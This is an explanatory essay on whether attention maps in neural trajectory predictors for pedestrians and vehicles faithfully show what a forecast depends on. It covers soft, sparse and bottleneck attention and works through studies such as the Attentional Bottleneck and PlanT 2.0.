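# Attention mechanisms as explanations of neural trajectory predictors

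## Trajectory prediction, attention, and what counts as an explanation

Trajectory prediction is forecasting where pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles or other moving agents will go, given where they have recently been. Self-driving cars and robots that move among people need these forecasts to plan their paths around others. Most current predictors are neural networks, and many contain attention layers. An attention layer computes a number, the attention weight, for each neighbour, part of the scene or past moment, and then combines those elements in proportion to their weights.

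The attention weights are easy to read out of the network and draw over a picture of the scene. Researchers often present the resulting attention map as an explanation of the forecast. For example, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025) write in *GContextFormer* that the way their predictor for vehicles on highway ramps weights neighbours helps to "expose reasoning attribution". Whether a map does this depends on what counts as an explanation and on some details of how the networks work.

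### The task and its error measures

A path here is a list of positions at equal time intervals. The predictor receives the recent positions of the target agent, whose future it has to forecast, and usually those of its neighbours, which are all the other moving agents in the scene. Many predictors also take a map or a camera image. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the task as learning the probability distribution of the target's next positions, given the last few positions of every agent present. Each person typically appears in only one training scene, so memorising individuals doesn't help. The network has to learn how an agent's future generally depends on its own past and on the agents around it.

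The most common pedestrian setup records a position every 0.4 seconds. The predictor receives eight positions (3.2 seconds) and predicts the next twelve (4.8 seconds), as in *Intention Enhanced Diffusion Model for Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025). Each position has two coordinates, so the input is sixteen numbers per agent and the output is twenty-four numbers for the target.

Two error measures dominate the field, and *A Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction Benchmark and Annotation Framework for Unstructured Scenes* (2026) defines them in the usual way. Write $p_t$ for the true position at future step $t$, $\hat{p}_t$ for the predicted one, and $T$ for the number of predicted steps. Then the average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) are

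$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{p}_T - p_T\rVert .$$

If a forecast drifts a further 10 centimetres from the true path at each of the twelve steps, its FDE is 1.2 metres and its ADE is 0.65 metres.

The same past can lead to different futures, since a walker may pass a bench on either side. Most predictors therefore output several candidate paths, and researchers score the best one. *Trajectory Prediction Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists these best-of-several scores as minADE and minFDE. Makansi and colleagues point out that the scores are biased because the other candidates don't affect them, so a predictor with one good guess and five absurd ones can score as well as a predictor with six good guesses.

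None of these errors shows which inputs a forecast used. On an ordinary pavement, a network that only extends the target's past motion could reach the same ADE as one that tracks the neighbours closely. This is a large part of why people turn to attention maps.

Five datasets come up again and again:

- ETH-UCY combines two sets of pedestrian recordings, with five scenes and 1,536 pedestrians.
- The Stanford Drone Dataset covers 20 scenes on the Stanford campus, with more than 11,000 pedestrians, cyclists, skaters, cars and other agents.
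- *nuScenes* (2019) consists of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, chosen by hand, with labels twice a second and a detailed map.
- Argoverse 2, which Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Argoverse 2*, released, has 250,000 scenarios from six US cities, each with 5 seconds to observe and 6 to forecast.
- The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has about 103,000 driving scenarios of 20 seconds, from which researchers cut examples with 1 second of history and 8 seconds of future.

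The makers of the last two datasets searched their recordings for interesting interactions, as *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains for the Waymo data. This selection matters for any question about neighbours, because a good predictor gains little from using them when none come near the target, whatever weights its attention layer gives them.

### The parts of a predictor

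Makansi and colleagues describe a general design that fits most predictors. An encoder turns each agent's past positions into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the motion. A second module computes a vector for each pairing of the target agent with a neighbour, then merges these vectors into a single summary. The simplest way to merge them is to take an average, which gives every neighbour equal weight. Attention instead computes a weight for each neighbour. In predictors that use a map or an image, a similar module combines features of the scene. Finally, a decoder uses the target's own vector and the summary to produce the future path, or several candidate paths.

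The target's own history bypasses the attention layer that weights the neighbours and goes straight to the decoder. The decoder might therefore make a good forecast from that history while hardly using the summary of the neighbours. The attention layer would still produce weights over the neighbours, and a picture of those weights would look much the same as if the decoder relied heavily on the summary.

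### Soft attention, step by step

The form of attention that most predictors use is soft attention. Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, used it to weight regions of a photograph while a network wrote a caption, and the calculation has changed little since. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) writes it in general form with three kinds of vector. The network computes a query $q$ from whatever it is currently working on, here the target agent. From each element $i$ that it could draw on, here each neighbour, it computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Then

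$$e_i = \text{score}(q, k_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}, \qquad c = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i .$$

The first step scores each neighbour by how well its key matches the query. The second step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The third step adds up the values in proportion to those weights, and the layer passes on the sum $c$. The score can come from a small neural network or from a simple product of the key and the query. Normally nobody supplies correct weights during training. The network adjusts its scoring, along with everything else, in whatever way reduces the forecast error.

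A pedestrian might have three neighbours: one walking towards them, one alongside and one far behind. If the layer scores these neighbours 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which total 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The oncoming walker would stand out clearly on an attention map.

The arithmetic alone is reason to interpret the 0.67 with some caution. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would have produced exactly the same weights. The weights also sum to one even if no neighbour matters, and a single neighbour gets a weight of 1 regardless of what it is doing. Some designs reduce this problem, such as that of Xu and colleagues, which multiplies the whole sum by a gate, another computed number that can shrink the sum towards zero. However, a map of the weights alone does not show the gate's effect.

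A neighbour's contribution to the sum also depends on its value vector, which is multiplied by the weight. Suppose the three value vectors in the example have lengths 0.1, 3 and 1. The contributions then have sizes 0.07, 0.73 and 0.09. The person alongside supplies most of what the layer passes on, but the attention map still highlights the oncoming walker. These lengths are invented, but the formula allows them.

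Soft attention gives every element a nonzero weight, while hard attention keeps some elements and discards the rest. In the hard version that Xu and colleagues tried for image captioning, the network uses the weights as probabilities to draw one image region at random, then passes on only that region's features. This makes training more difficult because a random choice has no smooth gradient, whereas ordinary gradient methods work on the soft version. A hard map supports a stronger claim than a soft one, because a discarded element contributed no content through that layer at that step. The element may still have reached the output by another route. In the captioning network, the decoder's starting state is set by an average over all the image regions, so every region has some path to the caption before the first hard choice.

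### Places, moments, heads and layers

The three equations also work for elements other than neighbours. The elements can be image patches or road segments, so that the weights spread over places, or the target's own earlier positions, so that the weights spread over past moments. *Wayformer* (Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of predictors, built at the self-driving car company Waymo, that apply attention to the target's history, the nearest neighbours, the nearest road segments and the traffic lights. One version puts all these inputs into a single pool, and another alternates between layers that weight moments and layers that weight agents and road segments.

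Wayformer is a transformer, a type of network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. The layer then combines their results and processes them further before the next layer repeats the procedure. In the original design, every input element has its own query, so each head produces a full grid of weights, from every element to every other. The encoder had six layers with eight heads each, so it produced 48 grids for one input.

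Vaswani and colleagues suggested, as a side benefit, that this kind of attention "could yield more interpretable models". Two features of the design make the attention weights harder to interpret. First, a residual connection adds each attention layer's input back to its output, so information can bypass the layer. Second, after the first layer, the vector in a given neighbour's slot already contains information from the rest of the scene, so a large weight on that slot in the fourth layer is only partly a weight on that neighbour.

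To get a single attention map from such a network, researchers have to choose how to merge the grids. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) compares three methods: averaging the heads in the last layer, adding up the weights from all heads and layers, and attention rollout, which multiplies the layers' grids together with an allowance for the residual connections. The three can rank the same objects differently, so a published map depends on the merging method as well as the network.

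Transformers remain standard in this field. *Beyond Self-Play* (2026), on traffic simulation, uses Wayformer as its motion predictor, and Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) studies a family of transformers that jointly forecast other agents' motion and plan the car's own.

### Three claims about an attention map

When someone shows an attention map and calls it an explanation, they may be making any of three claims.

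The most modest claim is that the map shows what the layer weighted. This is true if the software is correct and the merging method is stated, but it concerns a step inside the network. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez note that a weight describes how strongly a layer routes information from one element to another, not how much the first element affects the output.

A stronger claim is that the attention map is faithful, meaning that it shows what the forecast depends on. If the map highlights the oncoming walker, moving or removing that walker should change the predicted path much more than doing the same to a neighbour with hardly any weight.

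The remaining claim is that the attention map is plausible, meaning that it looks right to a person. A map with its weight on a pedestrian at the kerb is plausible because a human driver would watch that pedestrian, even if the pedestrian has no effect on the network's output.

The terms "faithful" and "plausible" come from research on language models, where the standard reference is Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't already know how the model reached its output, so they can only rate the explanation's plausibility. Showing that people perform better with an explanation than without it doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation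 when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the system and would perform better as a result, even though the highlighting had no connection with how the system reached its answers.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model made its forecast, even if the model overlooked something important on the road. Suppose a predictor ignores a child who is stepping off the kerb. A faithful explanation of its forecast gives the child no importance. That will look wrong to most people, but an engineer needs to know that the predictor ignored the child.

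One argument for trusting attention more than other explanations is that its weights are part of the computation that produced the forecast, not something constructed afterwards. Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021) argue more generally, in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, that a transparent system yields faithful explanations by design, while explanations produced after the fact may serve more to persuade users than to reveal how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg reject this inference. They hold that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other, and they cite attention as a case where researchers on text models assumed faithfulness and later disputed it. The bypasses and value vectors described above seem to support their view, because they show that weights can take part in a computation without having much influence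 on its result.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model must lose something, so anyone who looks hard enough will always find an input where it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which kinds of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, and adds that a test must be one the explanation could fail.

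### A driving example

In Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's study of PlanT 2.0, only some of the three claims hold. PlanT 2.0 is a transformer that plans the path and speed of a simulated self-driving car from a list of the objects around it. It doesn't forecast anyone else's motion, but people interpret its attention weights the same way they interpret a forecaster's. To find out which objects affected a plan, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez removed them one at a time and reran the model. They called an object relevant if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or shifted the planned path by more than 1.5 metres on average. They set the thresholds this high because PlanT's output varies somewhat even when only the order of the objects in the list changes.

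In one scene, the car approaches an intersection. Another car directly ahead is leaving the intersection, and a third is crossing the planned path. The attention weights, summed over all heads and layers, highlight the car ahead but not the crossing car. Yet removing the crossing car changes the plan, while removing the car ahead barely changes it.

So the map accurately shows what the layers weighted, but it is unfaithful. It is probably also plausible at a glance, since drivers watch the car in front, though this is a guess because nobody rated the maps in this study. PlanT learned to drive by imitating a rule-based program that sets its speed largely by the vehicle ahead. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT may therefore have learned to attend to that vehicle even in scenes where it no longer matters.

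One scene shows only that such a gap can occur. Across the study's more than 80,000 scenes, attention often found the right object. With a generous cut-off, the summed weights identified the relevant object about 85 percent of the time at intersections that had only one. False alarms were the bigger problem. With a much stricter cut-off, only about half of the objects the weights flagged at intersections had a real effect on the plan.

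### Who wants these explanations

*Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of interpretability among the field's main difficulties and gives safety and trust as the reasons it matters. But people who want explanations want different things from them.

Developers want to find faults. If a predictor keeps predicting that pedestrians will walk through a wall, they need to know whether it ignored the wall or used the information about it badly, because the repairs differ. An unfaithful attention map sends them to the wrong part of the system, and if it looks plausible, it may stop them from looking at all. Safety assessors cannot test every situation a car might meet, so they want evidence that the model relies on sensible cues in the situations they did test. After a crash, courts and insurers ask what the system responded to, and according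 to Zablocki and colleagues they need explanations that are exhaustive and precise.

Passengers, by contrast, want to know whether they can trust the car, and they have little time to study an explanation. Zablocki and colleagues report user studies in which explanations raised trust more when they came before the car acted, and others in which too much information made people anxious. A short, plausible picture meets those needs quite well, but it is dangerous because it can raise a passenger's trust just as much when the car has missed the crossing vehicle.

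## How limiting a network's input makes its attention selective

An attention map is easiest to interpret when most of the scene has zero weight, but ordinary soft attention never produces such a map. Some predictors therefore discard part of the input, while others pass the scene through a bottleneck, a narrow internal representation that can carry only part of the input's information. Both methods produce cleaner maps, but several further conditions must hold before a blank area proves that the forecast did not use what was there.

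### Why soft attention need not select

Training pushes a network towards a low forecast error, usually without penalising it for giving every input a little weight. Softmax can't discard an input entirely, because its weights are always positive. Martins and Astudillo (2016) set out to remove this limitation in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*. Leaving weights below a cut-off out of an attention map changes only the picture, because the network still used those weights to make its forecast.

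How far a small weight holds an element back depends on what the network does next. In some designs the layer never adds up the weighted features. It multiplies the feature vector $f_i$ at each place by its weight and leaves the result where it was:

$$a_i = \alpha_i f_i .$$

If a place has features (3, 4) and gets a weight of 0.01, the next layer receives (0.03, 0.04). The ratio between the two numbers is unchanged, and a later layer can recover the original features by multiplying by 100. A step that rescales every vector to length one would also remove the effect of the weight, since it gives (0.6, 0.8) for any positive weight. A place that looks dark on an attention map because its weight is low may therefore still have passed its features to the output in full.

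Adding the weighted vectors together is a stronger restriction. Once a layer has summed thousands of vectors into one, later layers generally can't recover the individual vectors, and large contributions tend to obscure small ones.

### Ways to force a choice

One way to make a network selective is to have it compute a location and pass on only the features inside a small window around it. CAR-Net, a trajectory predictor, processes aerial images through a movable window of this kind. A hard-edged window blocks all information outside it from passing through this route, but it makes training difficult because its contents change abruptly as it moves, and gradient methods need smooth changes. Blurring the edges makes training easier but lets in some of the surroundings.

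A programmer can also write a rule for which neighbours receive attention. *TPPO* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2020) gives a pedestrian's neighbour a weight of 1 if the cosine of its bearing angle from the walking direction is above −0.2, and 0 otherwise. This keeps everyone within roughly 100 degrees on either side and drops those behind. On the five ETH-UCY scenes, the rule gave an average ADE of 0.39 metres, against 0.41 for soft weights learned from the same angles. In an older predictor, Social GAN, the soft weights did slightly better, so neither has a clear advantage in accuracy. The rule's zero weights are exactly zero, but they come from the programmers' belief that people ignore whoever is behind them, not from anything the network learned.

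Other predictors learn a score for each neighbour and keep only the high-scoring ones. *SRA* (2026) describes an add-on for existing predictors that computes a quick score for every pair of agents, from a learned affinity plus simple geometry such as the distance at closest approach, and keeps the top five neighbours for each target. This is partly to reduce computation. With 30 agents, the computationally heavy part of the network handles only 150 of the 870 ordered pairs. *SGCN* (2021), another pedestrian predictor, prunes weak interactions with a fixed threshold and then normalises the rest with Zero-Softmax. An ordinary softmax would give pruned neighbours a positive weight again, because the exponential of zero is one.

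#### Sampling with Gumbel-softmax

A network can also draw its selection at random, with better-scoring elements more likely to come up. The difficulty, as with the hard attention for image captions, is that a random draw has no smooth gradient. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, offered a way round this that several trajectory predictors have taken up. It starts from an exact method of sampling. Take the logarithm of each element's probability $\pi_i$, add a random number $g_i$ from the Gumbel distribution, and pick the element with the largest total. This picks element $i$ with probability $\pi_i$. Jang and colleagues then replace "pick the largest" with a softmax that has a temperature $\tau$:

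$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)} .$$

Lowering the temperature sharpens the choice. If the two best totals differ by 1, the runner-up gets 37 percent of the winner's weight at $\tau = 1$, about 14 percent at $\tau = 0.5$, and around three parts in a quadrillion at $\tau = 0.03$. Its weight reaches exactly zero only in the limit as $\tau$ approaches zero. Very low temperatures also make the gradients noisy, so training usually starts at a higher temperature and gradually lowers it. In a variant called straight-through, the network makes an all-or-nothing choice when it computes its output and uses the smooth version only for the gradients. This gives true zeros, but the gradients don't quite match the function the network computed.

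Huang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Sparse Interaction Graphs of Partially Detected Pedestrians for Trajectory Prediction*, built a pedestrian predictor on this method. For each target, $n$ heads each draw one neighbour, and the layer averages the draws, so a target depends on at most $n$ neighbours at each time step. They lowered the temperature from 0.5 to 0.03 during training. They also added a "ghost agent" whose features are all zero, which a head can draw when no neighbour matters. A plain top-five rule keeps five neighbours whenever at least five are present, even if none of them matters.

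Their simulations give some idea of the extra neighbours' effect. In one scene, six people wander about near the edges while a seventh runs at a robot. The robot and the runner both swerved too sharply with $n = 16$, which is close to full connection, but with $n = 4$ the robot stepped around the runner naturally. In another, a robot meets eight people walking the other way, and with the selector switched off it made a U-turn. Huang and colleagues think the crowd's features had outweighed the robot's own in the weighted sum. These are single illustrative scenes, but they suggest that many small soft weights can add up to a real influence. On recorded crowds, sparsity improved accuracy less in denser scenes, where the best $n$ also tended to be larger.

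Sampling may draw different neighbours in a second run on the same scene, so an attention map from one draw applies only to the forecast made from that draw.

#### Sparsemax

Martins and Astudillo got exact zeros without any sampling. Their function, sparsemax, takes the scores $z$ and returns the closest set of nonnegative weights that sum to one. In practice this means subtracting a threshold $t$ from every score and setting anything negative to zero:

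$$\alpha_i = \max(0,\; z_i - t), \qquad \text{with } t \text{ chosen so that } \textstyle\sum_i \alpha_i = 1 .$$

If three neighbours have scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0, softmax gives them weights of about 0.47, 0.39 and 0.14. The sparsemax threshold for these scores is 0.6, so the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and exactly 0. With only two elements, sparsemax gives all the weight to the higher-scoring one when the scores differ by 1 or more. For the scores of 2, 1 and 0 in the earlier pedestrian example, it puts all the weight on the oncoming walker. Sparsemax has a gradient almost everywhere, so ordinary training works.

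*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) tested several of these devices on classification problems in which one known patch of the input determines the class and the others are background. Sparsemax improved the rate at which attention found the right patch by more than 10 percent. Keeping softmax but penalizing spread-out weights did not improve this rate. Hard attention also found the right patch more often, but it classified less accurately and took considerably more computation to train.

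The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes another approach, used in SPARTAN, a model that predicts how the objects in a scene will change. Its training penalises the number of nonzero attention links (an $L_0$ penalty), subject to the constraint that it predicts as well as a version with all its links. Without this constraint, the model with the lowest penalty would have no links at all.

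### The information bottleneck

Unlike these devices, which limit how many elements get through, the information bottleneck limits how much information gets through and lets it come from anywhere in the input. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, defined the relevant part of a signal as the part that helps predict something else. For example, a recording of speech contains far more information than a transcript, but nearly all of the extra information can be discarded if the aim is to know the words.

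Write $X$ for the input, $Y$ for what the network should predict, and $Z$ for the compressed summary in between. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. The best summary minimises

$$I(Z;X) - \beta\, I(Z;Y) .$$

The first term penalizes keeping information about the input, and the second rewards predictive power. With $\beta = 0$ there is no reward, so the best summary is a constant, which holds no information about the input. As $\beta$ grows, more detail is worth keeping. In a pedestrian forecast, a good value of $\beta$ would keep the oncoming walker in the summary and leave out the colour of the shop fronts.

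Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019), in *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, used this idea to learn masks for images. Their network hides pixels completely instead of dimming them. In one experiment, each image contained a small handwritten digit that set the correct label and one or three larger digits as distractions. The learned masks nearly always hid everything except the area around the small digit, and most runs reached 95 percent accuracy with one distracting digit and 90 percent with three. But the result depended heavily on the weight given to compression. The mask let the entire image through when the weight was too low and hid everything when it was too high.

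Another way to limit information is to add noise. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, took image classifiers that were already trained and replaced part of the signal at each place with random noise:

$$Z_i = \lambda_i R_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\,\varepsilon_i ,$$

where $R_i$ is the original feature, $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with the same mean and variance, and $\lambda_i$ lies between 0 and 1. This closes the loophole in plain rescaling. A later layer can still multiply a faint signal by 100, but it multiplies the noise as well. Schulz and colleagues then searched for the noisiest setting that left the classification intact and computed an upper limit on the bits still passing through each place. In a photograph of monkeys, up to 3 bits per pixel came through at the faces and almost none at a tree.

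Schulz and colleagues can guarantee that the classification doesn't need a region if the bottleneck passes zero bits from it, but they add that the network might still use the region when there is no noise. In a crowd, two people walking side by side towards the target carry almost the same information, so a bottleneck can keep either one and drop the other. The dropped person is unnecessary for the forecast, but a predictor without the bottleneck may well rely on both.

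### The Attentional Bottleneck

*Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020), from Waymo, is the best-known attempt to apply these ideas to driving. It builds on ChauffeurNet, an earlier Waymo network that predicts a self-driving car's own path by imitating expert drivers. Other software first detects the objects around the car. ChauffeurNet then receives a stack of top-down images, rather than camera images, showing the road map, speed limits, the intended route, the car's own past positions, traffic lights, and other road users (drawn as boxes). The traffic lights and road users are shown in five images each, to capture recent changes. Each image covers 80 by 80 metres. A convolutional network turns the stack into a grid of 50 by 50 cells, each with 128 numbers, and a recurrent network then predicts ten future positions one at a time.

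#### From rescaled features to a single vector

Kim and Bansal first tried standard soft attention. They computed a softmax weight for each of the 2,500 cells, multiplied the cell's features by it ($a_i = \alpha_i f_i$), and passed the whole rescaled grid to the recurrent network. The attention maps were vague and covered almost everything that might matter. The forecasts were also worse, with higher ADE and FDE than plain ChauffeurNet.

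In their own design, the grid no longer goes through. The network joins each weighted feature to a code $v_i$ for its position, processes the pair with a small neural network $g$, and adds up the results:

$$z = \sum_{i} g\big([a_i;\, v_i]\big) .$$

A single vector $z$ replaces 320,000 numbers. The position codes, made of sines and cosines, are necessary because a sum doesn't preserve order. Without them, $z$ could record that there is a stopped car but not where. Kim and Bansal also made each cell's weight depend on the cells around it as well as its own features, using convolutions that skip cells to cover a wider area. A pedestrian running towards a crossing calls for a different response from one running along the pavement, and a single cell can't show the difference.

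Training used ChauffeurNet's usual losses, with no information penalty like $\beta$ and no reward for sparse maps. The pressure to select comes only from the narrowness of $z$, so there is no figure in bits for how much information passes through it.

When Kim and Bansal passed every input through the bottleneck, including the layout of the lanes, either the attention maps became dense again or the forecasts got worse. A road layout fills the whole picture and is hard to summarise in one vector. They therefore used a second convolutional network to encode the dense inputs, such as lane geometry and how the lanes connect, as a full grid. This grid goes straight to the recurrent network, with $z$ attached to every cell, and the bottleneck is reserved for inputs such as nearby vehicles.

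#### Measuring how sparse a map is

Kim and Bansal measured sparsity by the entropy of the weights:

$$S(\alpha) = -\sum_{i} \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i .$$

If the attention is uniform over all 50 by 50 cells, each weight is 1/2500 and the entropy is $\ln 2500$, about 7.8. If five cells share all the weight equally, the entropy is $\ln 5$, about 1.6. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of cells, which is 2,500 in the first case and 5 in the second.

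Entropy is a convenient summary, but it doesn't measure whether the map is right. Attention spread evenly over five cells has an entropy of 1.6 whether those cells cover empty tarmac or a cyclist. Entropy is also insensitive to small leftover weights. If one cell has a weight of 0.99 and the other 2,499 share the remaining 0.01, the entropy is about 0.13, which looks like a near-perfect selection even though no cell has a weight of zero.

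#### Results

The data came from the ChauffeurNet project and contained more than 26 million examples of expert driving, or about 60 days of continuous driving. On these, the Attentional Bottleneck had slightly lower ADE and FDE than plain ChauffeurNet, whereas plain attention had made both errors worse. The Attentional Bottleneck's maps also had lower entropy than those of the plain attention model.

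Kim and Bansal suggest that the forecasts improved because the model focused better on the relevant causes, but the new design also has a second encoder for the dense inputs, which the two simpler models lack, and this extra capacity may have helped on its own. Their comparisons between versions are more informative about the trade-off. Computing the weights from a wider view lowered the errors, the collision rate and the entropy. Adding position codes made the maps sparser and better aligned with objects, but it made the forecasts slightly less accurate, though still better than plain ChauffeurNet's. Kim and Bansal acknowledge "some tension" between the two aims.

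They found another limit when they trained the network to also forecast other road users, which tends to improve the car's own path. To predict where everyone is going, a network has to attend to everyone, so an attention map shared by both tasks would no longer show what mattered to the car. They therefore gave the forecasting task a separate attention layer over the moving objects. This limit is relevant to predictors that forecast all agents together, as many now do.

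In most of the published examples, the highlighted areas are ones a driver would name: a stop sign or a car ahead when the model slows down, the edge of the road on a bend, the gaps between parked cars on a narrow street. Kim and Bansal also edited some scenes. When they deleted the vehicles ahead from one scene, the attention moved from the vehicles to a stop sign. When they changed a red light to green in another, it moved from the light to the vehicles ahead. They conclude that the model focuses on the correct cues. The edits do show that the attention responds to the scene and does not always fall on the same places. But Kim and Bansal report how the attention map changed, and a test of faithfulness would compare the predicted paths.

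They also show failures in which the attention misses the oncoming lanes at an intersection, where a human driver would look both ways before turning. They suggest that either the driving model did not use the lanes or the attention failed to explain what the model did. The separate branch gives the second explanation some support, because it carries lane geometry to the output without going through the bottleneck. The model could therefore make full use of a lane where the map shows nothing. An engineer cannot tell from the map which explanation is right, even though the first would mean the model is dangerous and the second would mean only a harmless omission from the map.

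### When a zero weight proves that an input was not used

Suppose a predictor gives some neighbour a weight of zero. This proves that the forecast did not use the neighbour if four conditions hold:

1. The weight is exactly zero, not just small.
2. There is no bypass that carries the neighbour's information to the output.
3. No earlier layer mixed features across positions, so the neighbour's information is only in its own slot.
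4. The network did not compute the weights from the input that it discarded.

The Attentional Bottleneck doesn't fully exclude any cell, because its softmax gives all 2,500 cells positive weights. Even a cell with a small weight could have a large influence, since the network $g$ processes each cell's weighted features before they are summed and could amplify faint ones. Replacing softmax with sparsemax would address both problems. Sparsemax can set weights to exactly zero, and $g$ can't recover anything from a feature multiplied by zero.

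The bypass is deliberate. Because of it, the bottleneck's weights cannot show that the forecast ignored lanes or anything else in the dense branch. They seem better able to show this for other vehicles and pedestrians, whose information appears to reach the forecast only through the single vector $z$.

Mixing is a problem for them too. Before the attention layer, ChauffeurNet's convolutional encoder combines information over a large area around each cell. A parked van may leave traces in the features of cells several metres away, and these cells can have high weights while the van's own cells have low ones. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) examined this problem in text classifiers. These apply attention weights to internal vectors, one per word, that already contain information from the surrounding words. On a scale from 0 (one word determines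 the vector) to 1 (all words matter equally), the average spread of influence ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, depending on the dataset and the network. Sparse attention picked out a few internal vectors, but Meister and colleagues could not trace those back to a few words. As they made the attention sparser, it agreed less with other measures of which words mattered. Sparsemax probably did better in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* because each patch there was a separate piece of the input.

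The condition on how the network computes its weights is the easiest to overlook. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies a method that trains two networks together. A selector takes an entire image and picks the important pixels, and a predictor classifies the image from those pixels alone. With one pixel per image, the pair recognised handwritten digits with 96 percent accuracy, although no single pixel contains that much information. The selector had identified the digit from the full image and encoded it in the location of the pixel it picked, using one location for a three and another for a seven. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, selecting one feature is enough to encode the class this way.

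Zhmoginov and colleagues produced the same effect on purpose. They added four plain rectangles to images of digits, and the trained masks revealed certain rectangles while often avoiding the digit altogether. Accuracy was about 99 percent, but it fell to about 33 percent for some digits when they randomly disturbed the masks, because the pattern of revealed rectangles no longer worked as a code. Training with disturbed masks from the start moved the attention onto the digits and kept average accuracy above 93 percent.

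A trajectory predictor could similarly encode information in its choice of which objects to keep. For example, a selector could keep a parked car whenever a cyclist approaches from the left, and a lamp post otherwise. The decoder could then learn to predict braking whenever it receives the parked car. The cyclist would determine the forecast despite having a weight of exactly zero, even if none of its information bypassed the selector or was mixed into the features of other objects. This could happen without anyone intending it, because ordinary training favours any code that lowers the error.

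A less contrived case arises when an input matters only because it determines which other inputs matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a patient with chest pain. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, indicates whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray will be more informative about the patient's risk. A selector can use the blood test to choose between them and then leave the test out of the explanation. A traffic light could be such an input if its colour determines whether crossing cars are relevant.

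In the Attentional Bottleneck, each weight depends on every cell, because the encoder mixes information from across the scene and the softmax then divides by a sum over all the cells. When Kim and Bansal deleted the vehicles from a scene, the weight on the stop sign changed. Their map therefore fails all four conditions for at least part of the input. It may still point to the right objects much of the time, but a dark area is only a reason to suspect that the model ignored an object, which needs checking by removing the object and running the model again.

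Some designs come much closer to a guarantee. If a network scores each neighbour separately, using only that neighbour's features and the target's, then removing a neighbour with zero weight leaves the other weights unchanged, because the sparsemax threshold depends only on the scores above it. The weights also stay the same if the neighbour behaves differently, as long as its score does not exceed the threshold. In the example with scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0, the last could rise to 0.6 without changing any weight. The guarantee therefore covers the neighbour's actual behaviour and small variations on it, but not everything it might have done.

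The predictor of Huang and colleagues doesn't have this property, despite its strict limit on neighbours. Its selector first lets the target's neighbours influence one another's scores, because one person may draw attention away from another. A discarded neighbour can therefore have affected which others were kept. The part that processes the selected neighbours also has three layers, so information about a discarded neighbour may still reach the target through a kept neighbour who attends to that person.

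### Selecting stored paths instead of inputs

Vivekanandan, Abouelazm and Zöllner (2026), in *Recall to Predict*, use Gumbel-softmax for a different purpose, to select from a bank of 4,096 vehicle trajectories recorded in real driving. For each forecast, their predictor picks six trajectories with the straight-through method, and a decoder then adjusts them to the scene. On the Argoverse 2 test set, the best of the six forecasts ended an average of 1.33 metres from the true position, against 1.17 metres for the strongest predictor in their comparison. They argue that an engineer can see exactly which trajectories the network selected before the decoder adjusted them.

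Selecting outputs does make a network easier to understand, but it shows which forecasts were under consideration, whereas selecting inputs is meant to show what a forecast is based on. If the network retrieves "slow down and stop", the choice is easy to understand, but the car might be stopping for a pedestrian or for the vehicle in front. *Learn to Quantify Social Interaction with Constraints for Pedestrian Walking* (2026) likewise uses Gumbel noise to assign each pair of pedestrians one of a small set of interaction patterns. The pattern describes the kind of interaction, and choosing it doesn't discard a neighbour.

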